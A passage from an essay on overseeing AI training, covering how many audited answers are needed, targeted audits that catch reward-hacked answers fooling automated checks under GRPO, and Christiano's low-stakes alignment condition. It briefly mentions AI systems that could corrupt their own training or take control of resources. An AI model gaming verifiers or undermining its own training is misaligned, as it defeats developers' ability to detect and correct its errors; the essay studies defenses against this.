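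The number of answers checked matters more than the share checked. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) shows that if a learner choosing among K options finds out only n of its T results, no method can guarantee an average regret below the order of √(ln K/n). This limit doesn't depend on T. With ten options, and again ignoring constants, it is about 5% after 1,000 checks and 2.4% after 4,000. A developer whose model writes ten times as many answers therefore doesn't necessarily need ten times as many checks to learn which methods work, though each remaining flaw will appear in ten times as many answers.

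If each check takes two hours, a venue with 100 checker hours a week would take 20 weeks to complete 1,000 checks. Those checks would probably miss a flaw that affects only one answer in 10,000.

Targeted audits can help. In one setting in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), correcting rewards with full audits raised the share of correct answers from 30.5% to 97.2% and cut the share that fooled the ordinary check from 39.1% to 1.7%. A selective version used about 72 audits per run instead of 293. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* starts with questions on which few answers pass the ordinary check. This makes sense under GRPO because a false pass does the most damage where passes are rare. If only one of eight answers passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.38 for each passing answer when seven pass. The method also penalizes every false pass it catches, which could supplement the other remedies.

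Deep checks can be slow too, so a correction may arrive a month after the answer. The developer can withhold the reward only for the sampled answers, or use the checks' results to decide when to roll back.

### When late correction is good enough

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes a condition under which developers can safely correct errors late. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

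More formally, let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make, and k the number of decisions the system makes before the developers can retrain it on the latest data. Over T decisions, the aim is to lose no more than the order of

ρk√T

compared with a system that reliably does what people want. The loss per decision shrinks as T grows, and four times as many decisions halve it.

The argument is that developers don't have to anticipate every difficult case, because they can train on the cases that come up. The system may answer a new kind of question badly until the next retraining, but it can do at most ρk of damage by then. If each answer can cost at most $1 and the system writes 24,000 answers before retraining, a new kind of error costs at most $24,000.

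Christiano assumes that developers can eventually score the decisions well. For some decisions feedback takes years, and the realistic aim is to do as well as a reliable system would be expected to. The mathematical guarantee covers only simpler (convex) learning problems. Christiano gives reasons to expect a similar guarantee for neural networks but does not prove it.

Speed and copying make the condition harder to meet because k is measured in decisions, not days. If developers run ten times as many copies of a system and still need a day to retrain it, ten times as many decisions go uncorrected. Retraining faster helps only with errors people have already found. Cursor can release a new version of Composer about every five hours, and users usually respond to an edit within an hour. That is quick enough to correct annoying edits, but a security flaw in the same code may take a year to surface.

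Some single errors are also too harmful. A vulnerability in curl can reach billions of devices, and a false research finding does more damage the longer other people build on it, so ρ can grow with the detection lag. The condition also rules out AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. Developers can lower ρ by requiring a person to approve anything irreversible, but that person has to find the flaw in time.

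Christiano warns that a low-stakes world can still be dangerous. Even if every large change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days, things can get steadily worse when people don't understand the pieces. Developers may then retrain the system every day and reward the same mistakes each time.
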